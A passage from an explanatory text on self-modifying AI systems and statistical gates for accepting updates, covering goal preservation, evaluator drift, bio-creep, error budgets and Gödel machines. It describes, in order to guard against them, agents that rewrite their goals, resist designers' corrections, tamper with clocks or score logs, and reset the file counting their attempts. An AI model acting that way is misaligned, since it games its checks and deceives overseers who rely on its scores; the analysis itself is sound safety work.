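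Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, the agent takes an action in the world at each step and can also choose its next goal. Its goal at step t is a utility function uₜ, which gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. Let hₖ be everything that has happened up to step k, and let γ, a number below 1, be the discount factor that makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, each of which maximizes the expected value of a different sum:

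- The *hedonistic* agent maximizes Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ). It scores each future step by the goal it will have then.
- The *ignorant* agent maximizes Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) and assumes that its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) will pick every later action. It uses its present goal but overlooks the effect of self-modification on its behavior.
- The *realistic* agent also maximizes Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ), but it predicts later actions from the policies it will actually have by then.

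Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its goal with one that gives every situation the full score of 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Suppose also that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and that an agent with the new goal would play carelessly and earn 0.1 by the old standard. Counting from the next move, the three agents would value their options like this:

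| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gets a perfect score without winning a game, and might then act only to keep itself running. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal but could do so by accident, because it values changing the goal and keeping it equally. Only the realistic agent preserves its goal, as Omohundro predicted.

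Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will serve its original goal equally well. This is because switching to a worse policy would lower the total the agent expects by its present goal, and a perfect optimizer never chooses the lower total. Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only for a definite gain. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

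The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses the best action and foresees what each modification will do. It also protects only the goal, not the evidence used to judge whether the goal has been met. A realistic chess agent would refuse to redefine winning, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct that goal.

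### When the agent is not a perfect optimizer

Real systems make imperfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choice at the start may fall short of the best available total by a small amount ε. They proved that the expected loss after t steps, as valued at that time, can be as large as

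min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

and that an agent can come within a factor of γ of this limit.

The loss can grow because of discounting. Measured from the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so the agent may accept any later loss for which γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε. Suppose again that γ is 0.9 and the highest possible total is 10, and let ε be 0.1. The permitted loss is about 1 after 22 further steps and the full 10 after 44. A more short-sighted agent can deteriorate faster. If γ is 0.5, the highest possible total is 2, and the agent can lose all of it after five further steps.

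Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. A perfect optimizer whose utility function is wrong by at most ε in every situation can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and this limit doesn't grow over time. With an error of 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 5 or step 5,000, because it never switches to a policy that scores worse under its slightly wrong utility function. Tětek and colleagues found similarly stable limits for agents that have wrong beliefs about the world and for agents that discount the future too much.

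However, the limit on the error is a strong assumption, because a live metric can be badly wrong on the versions that score highest (the extremal form of Goodhart's law).

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the agent can make any modification at any time and nobody can correct it. They do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this much. The loss can grow because the margin ε applies only to the choice made at the start. If something outside the agent held every later version to the same margin when it ran, the loss could never exceed ε.

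### Which agent does a self-rewriting loop resemble?

A loop that tests candidates and keeps the high scorers does not plan, but its acceptance rule can evaluate future versions of the system in the same ways these agents do. Let M be the metric before an edit and M′ the metric after it. If edits cannot change the evaluator, the rule accepts candidate c over incumbent v when M(c) > M(v). It scores the changed system by the current metric, much as a realistic agent would.

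If the candidate can edit the evaluator, the loop compares the candidate's score under the edited metric with the current version's score under the original one, M′(c) > M(v), and behaves like the hedonistic agent. The candidate that altered the library's clock would have shown no gain if the old clock had timed it, and the gate would have rejected it.

The loop resembles the ignorant agent when an edit affects only later versions. For example, the loss of the permission rule did not affect whether the library's gate accepted an edit.

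H59 and agent 114 don't fit any of the three as well. Both falsified the records used to calculate the score but left its formula unchanged. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out this kind of tampering. So a loop's evidence needs protection even if its metric never changes.

Tětek and colleagues' formula does not apply directly to such a loop, because it describes an agent that weighs its whole discounted future. A one-hour trial does not count anything that happens later, so the loop can accept a change that brings a small gain today and a large loss next month.

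### Evaluators that are meant to change

Some tasks have no good fixed evaluator to protect. Nobody has an automatic test for whether a new scientific paper is good, and an agent may eventually solve every problem in a fixed set. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators improve along with the agents they judge. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

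The Red Queen Gödel Machine builds on Hyperagents, in which each entry in the archive contains an agent that does the task and a "meta-agent" that edits the code of both agents. That design extended self-editing beyond programming to tasks such as designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds evaluators to each entry, such as a paper or code reviewer, and the meta-agent can edit these too.

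The search runs in periods called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent, so all scores follow the same standard. Meanwhile, the system develops alternative evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For evaluators that review scientific papers, the answers are real decisions to accept or reject. At the end of the epoch, the system adopts the evaluator with the best anchor score, keeping the current one if there is a tie.

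To be cautious, the anchor score uses a low percentile of the success rates consistent with an evaluator's results, so a short run of luck has little effect on it. At the fifth percentile, an evaluator that judged 80 of 100 examples correctly scores about 0.73, while one that judged 9 of 10 correctly scores about 0.64.

When a new evaluator takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 8 of 10 papers by writer A, and a stricter new reviewer accepts 5 of 10 by writer B. Writer A appears to be better, but the new reviewer might have accepted only 3 of A's papers. Deleting A's old score removes the false comparison. The system keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can grade them if the search returns to writer A. It also keeps scores from fixed tests, such as whether a program runs correctly.

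In a comparison run without deletion, the ranking of agents hardly changed after the evaluator changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was at least 0.90. With deletion, the correlation settled well below 1. The old evaluator's scores would therefore have continued to influence the search after its replacement if they had not been deleted.

Iacob and colleagues also limit how much worse a new evaluator can be than the one it replaces. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true anchor score, the winner's true score is at most 2η below the incumbent's. This limit applies to each replacement separately, so if η is 0.01, ten replacements in a row could lower the true score by as much as 0.2. Keeping the earlier evaluators in every contest would prevent this accumulation, because the winner's true score could then be at most 0.02 below the best of theirs.

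### Did changing the evaluator help?

The clearest gain was in programming, where hidden tests provide an independent check. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent from the search with a changing evaluator passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for the best agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort, which passed 68.8 percent without improvements from either search. The changing evaluator here was a code reviewer that supplemented the ordinary tests.

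The results for writing papers depend more on the judges. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted an average of 40.5 percent of the papers by the best writer from the changing-evaluator search, compared with 21.8 percent for the fixed-evaluator search. Without the one reviewer that came from the new system itself, the averages are about 44 and 26 percent, so the advantage remains. But individual reviewers accepted from 5 to 86 percent of the best writer's papers, and no human reviewer read them. The results show that the writer got better at satisfying several automated judges, but they are weaker evidence that the papers improved.

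The new system's best agent had the highest average grade for writing mathematical proofs, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a method designed by people. When Iacob and colleagues left out their own grader, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed method 4.08. The human-designed method also earned full marks more often.

Changing the evaluator did let the researchers correct a bias. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Each time they replaced a reviewer, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with 80 percent of the known decisions, but it was less accurate than the lenient reviewer.

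This correction changes the standard itself. Some of the papers the old reviewer accepted may have been good, and the new reviewers earned credit for rejecting those too. The researchers chose to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for equal treatment, a choice they could not base on the known decisions alone.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore still has a protected layer. Its agents can rewrite the evaluators, but the anchor's answers, the scoring code and the rules for replacing an evaluator remain fixed. If the fixed evidence used to judge evaluators is biased, successive evaluators can come to share the bias. Gong and colleagues also warn that developers can reinforce an evaluator's blind spots when they revise it using outputs it selected earlier.

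### Separating evaluator drift from system change

When a system and its evaluator both change, either change may explain a rising score. Operators can separate the two effects by scoring an old version of the system with the new evaluator. Iacob and colleagues regrade stored work to save computation, but regrading can also test for drift.

Let M₀ and M₁ be the old and new evaluators, and v₀ and v₁ the old and new versions of the system. The recorded change is

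M₁(v₁) − M₀(v₀) = [M₁(v₁) − M₁(v₀)] + [M₁(v₀) − M₀(v₀)].

The first bracket compares the two versions by the same standard. The second shows how much an unchanged version's score moved because the standard changed.

Suppose the library uses an automated grader to score its assistant's answers out of 100. The old grader gave the old assistant 70, and the new grader gives the new assistant 82. The library then fills in the other two combinations:

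| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 70 | 66 |
| New grader | 80 | 82 |

The more generous grader accounts for 10 points of the 12-point rise, and the assistant for only 2. The old grader would have recorded a 4-point decline. The new assistant may, for instance, give friendlier answers with fewer references, and the two graders may weigh friendliness and references differently. Their scores can't establish which assistant is better, so a librarian would have to judge some of the answers directly.

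This method would expose the library's altered clock. The old version of the website would also take 120 milliseconds when timed by the new clock, which would show that none of the apparent improvement came from the website. The method would not expose agent 114, because that experiment used the same scoring function for every agent. Rescoring the original agent would show no evaluator drift, and the whole gain would look like genuine improvement. Finding the fault would require checking the agent's log against an independent record of the tools it had run.

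## Statistical tests for accepting an update, and what repetition does to them

A gate can adopt a worse version even when the log is accurate and the evaluator never changes. *Greedy acceptance* is the rule of adopting any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Sometimes a worse candidate scores higher by chance, and a system that rewrites itself every few hours has many opportunities to adopt one.

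### Why a higher score is not enough

Suppose the library tests each version of its assistant on 200 questions, and the candidate and the incumbent get different results on about 40 of them. A candidate that is really 1 percentage point worse will still score higher about 35 percent of the time, because some samples of 200 questions happen to favor the worse version.

Testing several candidates and keeping the best makes the problem worse. If the proposer offers ten candidates that are each 1 point worse than the incumbent, and their errors are independent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one outscores it. On average, the highest scorer appears nearly 4 points better. That lead comes from chance and won't carry over to readers' questions.

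A second test can show whether an update's gain was luck, but only if it uses new questions. For example, suppose a program stores guesses for 200 yes-or-no questions, a proposer changes one guess at a time, and a greedy gate keeps every change that raises the score. After one pass through the questions, the program scores 100 percent on the test but still gets only half of any new questions right. Real proposers are less direct, but they often see earlier results, and even learning only whether a change was accepted reveals a little about the test questions.

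Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe an agent that writes programs. In round 17, the proposer changed the agent's instructions so that it would finish once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5 to 64.5 percent, so the greedy gate accepted the change, but the agent then did worse on a separate set of test problems. Four improvements among six changed scores is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least four heads in six tosses 34 percent of the time.

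### Bio-creep

Drug trials have a related problem. When a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an existing one, its maker may need to show only that it is not much worse, using a noninferiority test. If every trial uses the most recently approved drug as its standard, the standard can fall a little each time, a gradual decline called *bio-creep*.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same thing could happen to diagnostic software that learns from new patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a protocol it approves in advance. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if at least one measure of performance rises and none falls by more than a set tolerance.

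Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90 percent of cases, and the gate accepts any update that makes it faster and lowers its accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point. Each of twenty successive updates makes the program faster and lowers its accuracy by 0.9 points. Every update passes, even if the test measures accuracy perfectly, and accuracy falls by 18 points, to 72 percent.

Feng and colleagues address this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. In the example, the second update would fail because it would leave the program 1.8 points less accurate than the original. With perfect measurement, no approved version could be more than 1 point less accurate than the best version approved before it.

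One simulation tested repeated updates with a tolerance of 5 points. Each proposed model lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A gate that compared candidates only with the latest version approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 78.8 to 71.5 percent and specificity from 78.7 to 71.9. Gates that took every approved version into account approved about one update and kept both measures near 78 percent.

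Comparing candidates only with the original version also worked in that simulation, but it does not protect later gains. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. Under the gate that used only the original version, the software got worse again and finished at 74.9 percent on both measures, compared with 79.9 percent under a gate that used every approved version. The gate that used only the latest version did slightly better, at 80.1 percent. Bio-creep therefore depends on which updates are proposed as well as on the gate.

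### An error budget for the whole run

A gate could drop the tolerance and require evidence of improvement, but errors would still build up over many tests. If a gate has a 5 percent chance of accepting a worthless candidate and tests 40 of them independently, it has an 87 percent chance of accepting at least one.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of any such mistake over the system's whole life. The method accepts statistical evidence in place of the proof that a Gödel machine requires.

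Let U(v) be the average score that version v would get over all the cases in the test population, and let

μ = U(c) − U(v)

be the true gain from replacing incumbent v with candidate c. The gate starts from the *null hypothesis* that μ ≤ 0, so the candidate is no better. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough. At the kth attempt, the gate must have at most a probability αₖ of accepting a candidate for which the null hypothesis is true. An update that changes nothing counts as a false acceptance too.

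The operators choose a total error budget δ, such as 5 percent, and divide it among the attempts. One possible schedule is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

If δ is 5 percent and attempt k is tested at level δ/[k(k + 1)], the first attempt is tested at 2.5 percent, the second at 0.83 percent and the twentieth at 0.012 percent. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms in the sum cancel, and the first K levels add up to δ × K/(K + 1). The total therefore never exceeds δ, however long the system runs.

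The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(any false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + ... ≤ δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier results. But each test must be valid given everything that has already happened, including how the proposer found the candidate. Operators must therefore fix the candidate, the incumbent and the test rule before drawing new evidence. They must also count failed attempts and cannot restart the count after a crash.

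If these conditions hold and U stays the same, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every accepted update truly improves U. If every one does, bio-creep can't occur, because it requires accepted updates that lower U. A gate that rejected everything would also satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee can't be used to predict how much the system will improve.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into strips. The system could change the number of strips, and its score was the share of 36 curves on which the estimate was accurate to within one thousandth. They knew the true score of every setting, so they could tell when an accepted update was not an improvement. Each simulated run had 40 rounds. When the gate accepted any candidate that scored higher on eight sampled comparisons, it adopted at least one non-improving update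 in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. With the error budget this never happened, and the average final score rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but the gate needed about nine times as many comparisons.

The dramatic figure supports collecting more evidence more strongly than it supports using a shared budget. A gate without a shared budget, which tested promising candidates at 5 percent each time, also made no mistakes and used slightly fewer resources. When Wu and colleagues required estimates accurate to within one ten-thousandth, even the eight-comparison gate made no mistakes.

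In a separate simulation with noisier evidence, the budget did make a difference, reducing the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0 percent under separate tests to 0.15–0.20 percent. But nearly all of the mistakes it prevented were updates that had no effect, not harmful ones. The budgeted gate also accepted fewer useful updates. When the best candidates offered only small gains, it accepted 0.3 per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests.

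### How much evidence a small gain needs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of paired observations, each of which compares the candidate and the incumbent on the same case. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a sufficient number is anything above

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where α is the permitted chance of a false acceptance and β is the chance of missing a real gain of size μ. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of accepting the candidate, β is 0.2.

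| True gain | Single test at the 5% level | Twentieth attempt under the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 180,000 | about 365,000 |
| 5 points | about 7,200 | about 14,600 |
| 10 points | about 1,800 | about 3,700 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the evidence needed, while moving from a single test to the twentieth attempt only doubles it. Small gains are therefore the main reason a test needs so much evidence. A library whose assistant answers 2,000 questions a day would need 90 days to confirm a single 1-point gain at the 5 percent level, even if it ran both versions on every question and a librarian could grade all the answers.

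The formula describes Hoeffding's test, which is cautious because it assumes nothing about the scores except their range. Operators often need fewer pairs than it requires. If the two versions get different results on only one question in ten, a standard approximation gives about 6,200 pairs to detect a 1-point gain in a single test and 20,000 at the twentieth attempt.

Wu and colleagues used a test of this more efficient kind to train an image classifier. They trained each candidate from the current incumbent, then compared the two on 25,000 random images. The first candidate was right where the incumbent was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.43 points better during development, but its counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, the second candidate was ahead by only 0.04 points. The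 run shows that the procedure works in real training, but two attempts are too few to show how often it would err over hundreds.

The permitted error shrinks with every attempt, so improvements become harder to detect over a long run. In the noisier simulation, a test limited to 512 observations had a 29 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 at the 5 percent level, but only a 4.6 percent chance at the stricter level for the tenth attempt. The best possible test would have had a 14.6 percent chance at that level. Wu and colleagues prove that if the permitted error levels add up to a fixed total and each attempt can yield only a limited strength of evidence, the system will almost surely accept a finite number of updates, however long it runs.

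Statisticians call this loss of power *alpha-death*. Feng and colleagues avoid it by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so the gate recovers the error allowance used on old tests. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 time points, or between two and three over 200 time points. For software that must keep improving indefinitely, they suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with the automatic gate handling the updates in between.

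### Gains on failed tasks and losses on successful ones

A proposer usually works from a system's failures, so its candidate updates may fix those failures but break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test to address this risk in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. A harness is the scaffold around an agent's language model.

Let Z be the share of tasks on which the incumbent fails, L the amount that changes on those tasks add to the overall score, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks where it succeeds. In the worst case every change on the successful tasks is a loss, so

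overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The gate requires L to be large enough and D small enough that the right-hand side stays positive after allowing for measurement error. Suppose an agent fails on 30 percent of its tasks and the gate permits D to be at most 0.05. A candidate that solves a fifth of the failed tasks gains 6 percentage points. It can lose at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points on the other tasks, so its net gain is at least 2.5 points before measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a run, with a limited total chance of error.

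This rule stops working when the agent becomes good. If the agent fails on only 4 percent of tasks, solving all of those would add 4 points, but the gate has to allow for a loss of 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, so even a perfect candidate cannot pass. Cai and colleagues' second rule subtracts each candidate's measured loss instead of the maximum, which lets the gate approve some candidates beyond the old ceiling. But they prove that, in the hardest cases, the minimum amount of evidence needed doubles each time the remaining room for improvement halves.

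In an experiment with data-science programming problems, a language model produced 288 changes to an agent's harness, and the gate approved two. When the researchers reran the candidates on other problems, 26 to 39 percent, depending on how the model had generated them, appeared to meet the same requirements. Those estimates are noisy, but extra trials confirmed that at least one rejected candidate really improved performance, by at least 5.6 points on the new problems. In the original test it had appeared to add 14.6 points on previously failed tasks, but with only 48 test problems, the lower confidence bound on its gain was 3.8 points, and the gate required 5.

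A limit on the average change also gives little protection to a small group of tasks. With D limited to 0.05, a group that makes up 5 percent of the successful tasks could fail completely. For the library, that group might be all the requests that involve restricted records. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter limit that applies to every group above a chosen minimum size, but in the worst case, halving that minimum doubles the number of test cases needed.

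### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Many newer gates measure evidence with *e-values*, which can be understood as the winnings from a bet that the candidate is better than the incumbent. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes half of their current money on each test question. The money grows by half if only the candidate answers correctly, halves if only the incumbent does, and otherwise stays the same.

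If the candidate is no better, the game is fair at best, so a player who starts with $1 will have at most $1 on average, however long they play. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. If it were higher, a player who stopped at $20 would finish with more than $1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. A gate that accepts the candidate when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false acceptance. In general, to keep that chance at or below α, the gate accepts at 1/α dollars.

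Eight straight wins turn $1 into $25.63, which is enough to accept the update. The four wins and two losses that passed the greedy gate in round 17 would have turned $1 into only $1.27, even if each had been a full win or loss.

This helps in a live system because the gate can check the money after every question and stop as soon as it reaches the target. An ordinary test of fixed size doesn't allow this, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result raises the chance of error. Wu and colleagues used bets of this kind in their simulations.

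### Limiting the share of bad updates

Gao and colleagues argue that trying to avoid even one false acceptance makes a gate too conservative. Their method, TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate* instead. This is the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, where an update counts as unacceptable if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerance ε:

FER = the average of (unacceptable updates accepted) / (all updates accepted),

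with the fraction set to zero if the gate accepts nothing. In the main experiments the limit on this rate was 30 percent and ε was 10 percentage points.

TRUST also uses a budget, but each acceptance relaxes the later tests. A budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds gives 0.01 per round. After R acceptances, the permitted error in the next test is 0.01 × (R + 1). The first update therefore has to turn $1 into $100, but after four acceptances the next has to reach only $20. This is safe because a bad update that is the fifth to pass makes up at most a fifth of the accepted updates, so the gate counts only a fifth of the permitted error against its budget.

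A language model can shift the budget toward candidates that look promising from their description and the results of earlier rounds. It must do so before the test starts, and it can't increase the total. If it judges badly, the system may miss improvements, but the limit on the false evolution rate still holds.

The tolerance also changes the bet, which is now that the candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent. A question on which both versions do equally well therefore counts slightly in the candidate's favor. With half the money staked, each tie multiplies the total by about 1.06. If the candidate were identical to the incumbent, $1 would grow to about $8.70 over 40 questions.

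TRUST also corrects for reused data. In each round, the gate draws up to 40 cases from a pool of 200 and then returns them, so after ten rounds it has used about 89 percent of the pool. Candidates may do better on these cases than on new ones because the proposer has learned from them. TRUST therefore raises the result it requires in proportion to the chance that the next case has been used before. In the main experiments, this correction amounted to up to 2 percentage points of score difference.

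Gao and colleagues chose that figure rather than estimating it from data, and they acknowledge that they have no method for finding the right value. If the true advantage from reuse is larger, the guarantee fails. In one series of tests without the correction, 23 percent of accepted updates brought no improvement. That share was 10 percent with the correction and zero when the correction was three times as strong. Wu and colleagues also reused images in the classifier experiment, but their narrower guarantee covers accuracy only on that fixed pool of images, not on new ones.

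### What TRUST achieved

Gao and colleagues ran the gates on three sets of tasks with two language models, repeating each of the six combinations five times for 30 rounds. They compared TRUST with greedy acceptance, two versions of Wu and colleagues' method, and PACE, a betting test that limits the error in each round separately. In the table, which averages the six combinations, an update counts as non-improving if it failed to raise the score on 300 separate test cases.

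| Gate | Accepted updates that were non-improving | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain (points) | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 | 4.96 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

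TRUST cut the share of non-improving updates from 45.59 to 2.78 percent and nearly eliminated the falls in performance. Its effect on the final result was much smaller, averaging 1.2 points better than greedy acceptance and worse in two of the six combinations. Greedy acceptance makes many mistakes, but it also accepts many more of the real improvements. TRUST's clearest benefit is stability, which matters for a live service because people use every version.

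The two Statistical Gödel Machines failed almost completely because the tests were small. With 40 observations, the Hoeffding version could accept a candidate in the first round only if the candidate appeared more than 32 points better, and by the thirtieth round the required gain was 52 points. Wu and colleagues' revised paper also allows betting tests, which this comparison did not use with their budget.

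Gao and colleagues deliberately gave the starting agent several weaknesses to fix, so large early gains were available, and a strict gate detects large gains most easily. An agent already tuned for months would have mostly small gains left. The error rates are also approximate, since 300 cases can't reliably show whether a small change helped or hurt.

### Does a small share of bad updates mean a small loss?

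A system's score can fall a long way even when the false evolution rate is zero. With a tolerance of 10 points, an update that lowers the score by 9 points does not count as unacceptable. Five such updates in a row would take a system from 80 percent to 35 percent while the false evolution rate stayed at zero. This is another case of bio-creep, which happens here because TRUST compares each candidate only with the latest incumbent.

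The false evolution rate also doesn't measure how bad the unacceptable updates are. Suppose two runs each accept ten updates. In the first, three of the updates lose 11 points each, and in the second, one loses 60. The second run's rate is a third of the first's, but its loss is nearly twice as large.

Gao and colleagues derive a separate limit on the expected total loss. Each accepted update contributes its actual loss up to ε, plus any excess over ε multiplied by the chance of error that the gate permitted in that round. The limit therefore controls rare disasters fairly well, but it allows many tolerable losses to add up. With ten accepted updates, losses within the tolerance could alone reach 100 points, the whole scale. In the experiments the largest falls averaged only 0.05 points, so TRUST performed far better than its guarantee requires. But the guarantee would not prevent bio-creep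 if a proposer kept offering slightly worse candidates.

Setting the tolerance ε to zero would close this gap, but the gate would then need more evidence to accept an update. Gao and colleagues' proof that TRUST eventually accepts nearly all improving candidates, given enough data, also requires a positive tolerance. Operators could instead keep the tolerance and add Feng and colleagues' comparison with every approved version, which limits how much the losses can add up. For a system with hundreds of versions, comparing each candidate with only the best few might be more practical.

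### A fixed metric, a fixed population and a protected layer

All of these tests check for improvement in the live metric. The library's 300-millisecond cutoff lowered P95 latency, so it would have passed any of them, and more data would only have strengthened the evidence for accepting a change that hurt readers. Cai and colleagues show that the 2ε limit described earlier for test errors also applies to the gap between metric and target. If the score of every possible output is within ε of its real value, a gain on the metric overstates the gain on the target by at most 2ε.

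The condition covers every version, so the deduction applies once to the whole chain, not to each update. With an error of half a point, a system that gained 18 points over 20 updates would still have gained at least 17 on the target. But the condition must hold for every output the system could produce, including those found by a search for high scores.

The tests also assume that the cases come from the same population throughout. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the proposed models were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The error-controlled gate approved some of them at those times, and sensitivity averaged 68.7 percent over the run, compared with 71.2 percent for keeping the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier protection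 against bio-creep holds only if all the data come independently from one unchanging distribution. Deployment can also change the population, as when users adapt to an assistant. Cai and colleagues can correct for this only if operators can bound the effect before releasing the update.

The tests also need a protected layer, in which Wu and colleagues include the record of the error budget. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that edits its own harness. The agent runs in isolated environments through a fixed interface. One check rejects edits to anything outside the harness, and another scans the test runs for metric gaming.

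The record of how much of the budget has been used is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect any score. Suppose an agent can edit the file that counts its attempts, and a cleanup of old files resets the count after every test. Each candidate is then tested as if it were the first, with a 2.5 percent chance of being falsely accepted. After 40 worthless candidates, the chance of having accepted at least one could be as high as 64 percent, although the operators believe they have limited it to 5 percent.

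## What an automatic acceptance test can and cannot prove

An acceptance test that requires a proof of improvement needs no error budget, because a change with a valid proof can't have passed by luck. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with this kind of test. The program may rewrite any part of itself as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### How the Gödel machine works

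The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for instance by answering the library's searches, and the other looks for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. These describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a *utility function* u, which measures how well the machine will do over the rest of its lifetime. A typical u is the expected total reward from now on.

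The proof searcher produces programs that would carry out a rewrite, and tries to prove for one of them that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching).

Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. The proof doesn't have to calculate either side. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes only a moment to install, it may be easy to show that the left side is larger.

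The Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. Schmidhuber says this is why the machine can't switch to a bogus function that promises huge rewards. The chess program's goal of giving every situation a full score would fail this test, so in this respect the Gödel machine acts like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

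### What its optimality theorem claims

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" if the machine's axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction). The proof holds for any utility function that designers can write in the machine's formal language. Here, "globally optimal" means only that making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

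The proof is short because the option of waiting already includes every rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose today's rewrite would bring 100 units of utility over the machine's life, while waiting would bring 120 because the machine would find a better one. Then the inequality is false, and a machine with sound axioms can't prove it.

The machine may still miss excellent rewrites. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must ignore any rewrite it cannot prove worthwhile, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile.

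Consistent axioms can also be false. The library's axioms might state that readers will search for the same things next year as this year. This creates no contradiction, but if readers change their habits, the machine may validly prove a false conclusion. Hardware also makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic version should prove only that statements are true with some probability.

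The theorem also holds for any u, however badly it represents the target. If u rewards only low P95 latency, a Gödel machine could prove that the library should cut off every search after 300 milliseconds. Schmidhuber describes tasks in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, and notes that it may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. A relaxed version of the gate accepts any rewrite that provably does no harm. It would accept a candidate that drops the library's permission rule if u does not include that rule.

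Finding proofs is the main practical difficulty. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs and gives each a share of the time equal to its assumed probability P. If the right program needs f steps, the search may need about f/P steps. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 12 instructions has a probability of one in a trillion, so a proof that takes one second to write could take over 30,000 years to find. The machine could later speed up its searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the initial one. This is why Wu and colleagues settled for statistical evidence.

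### Löb's theorem

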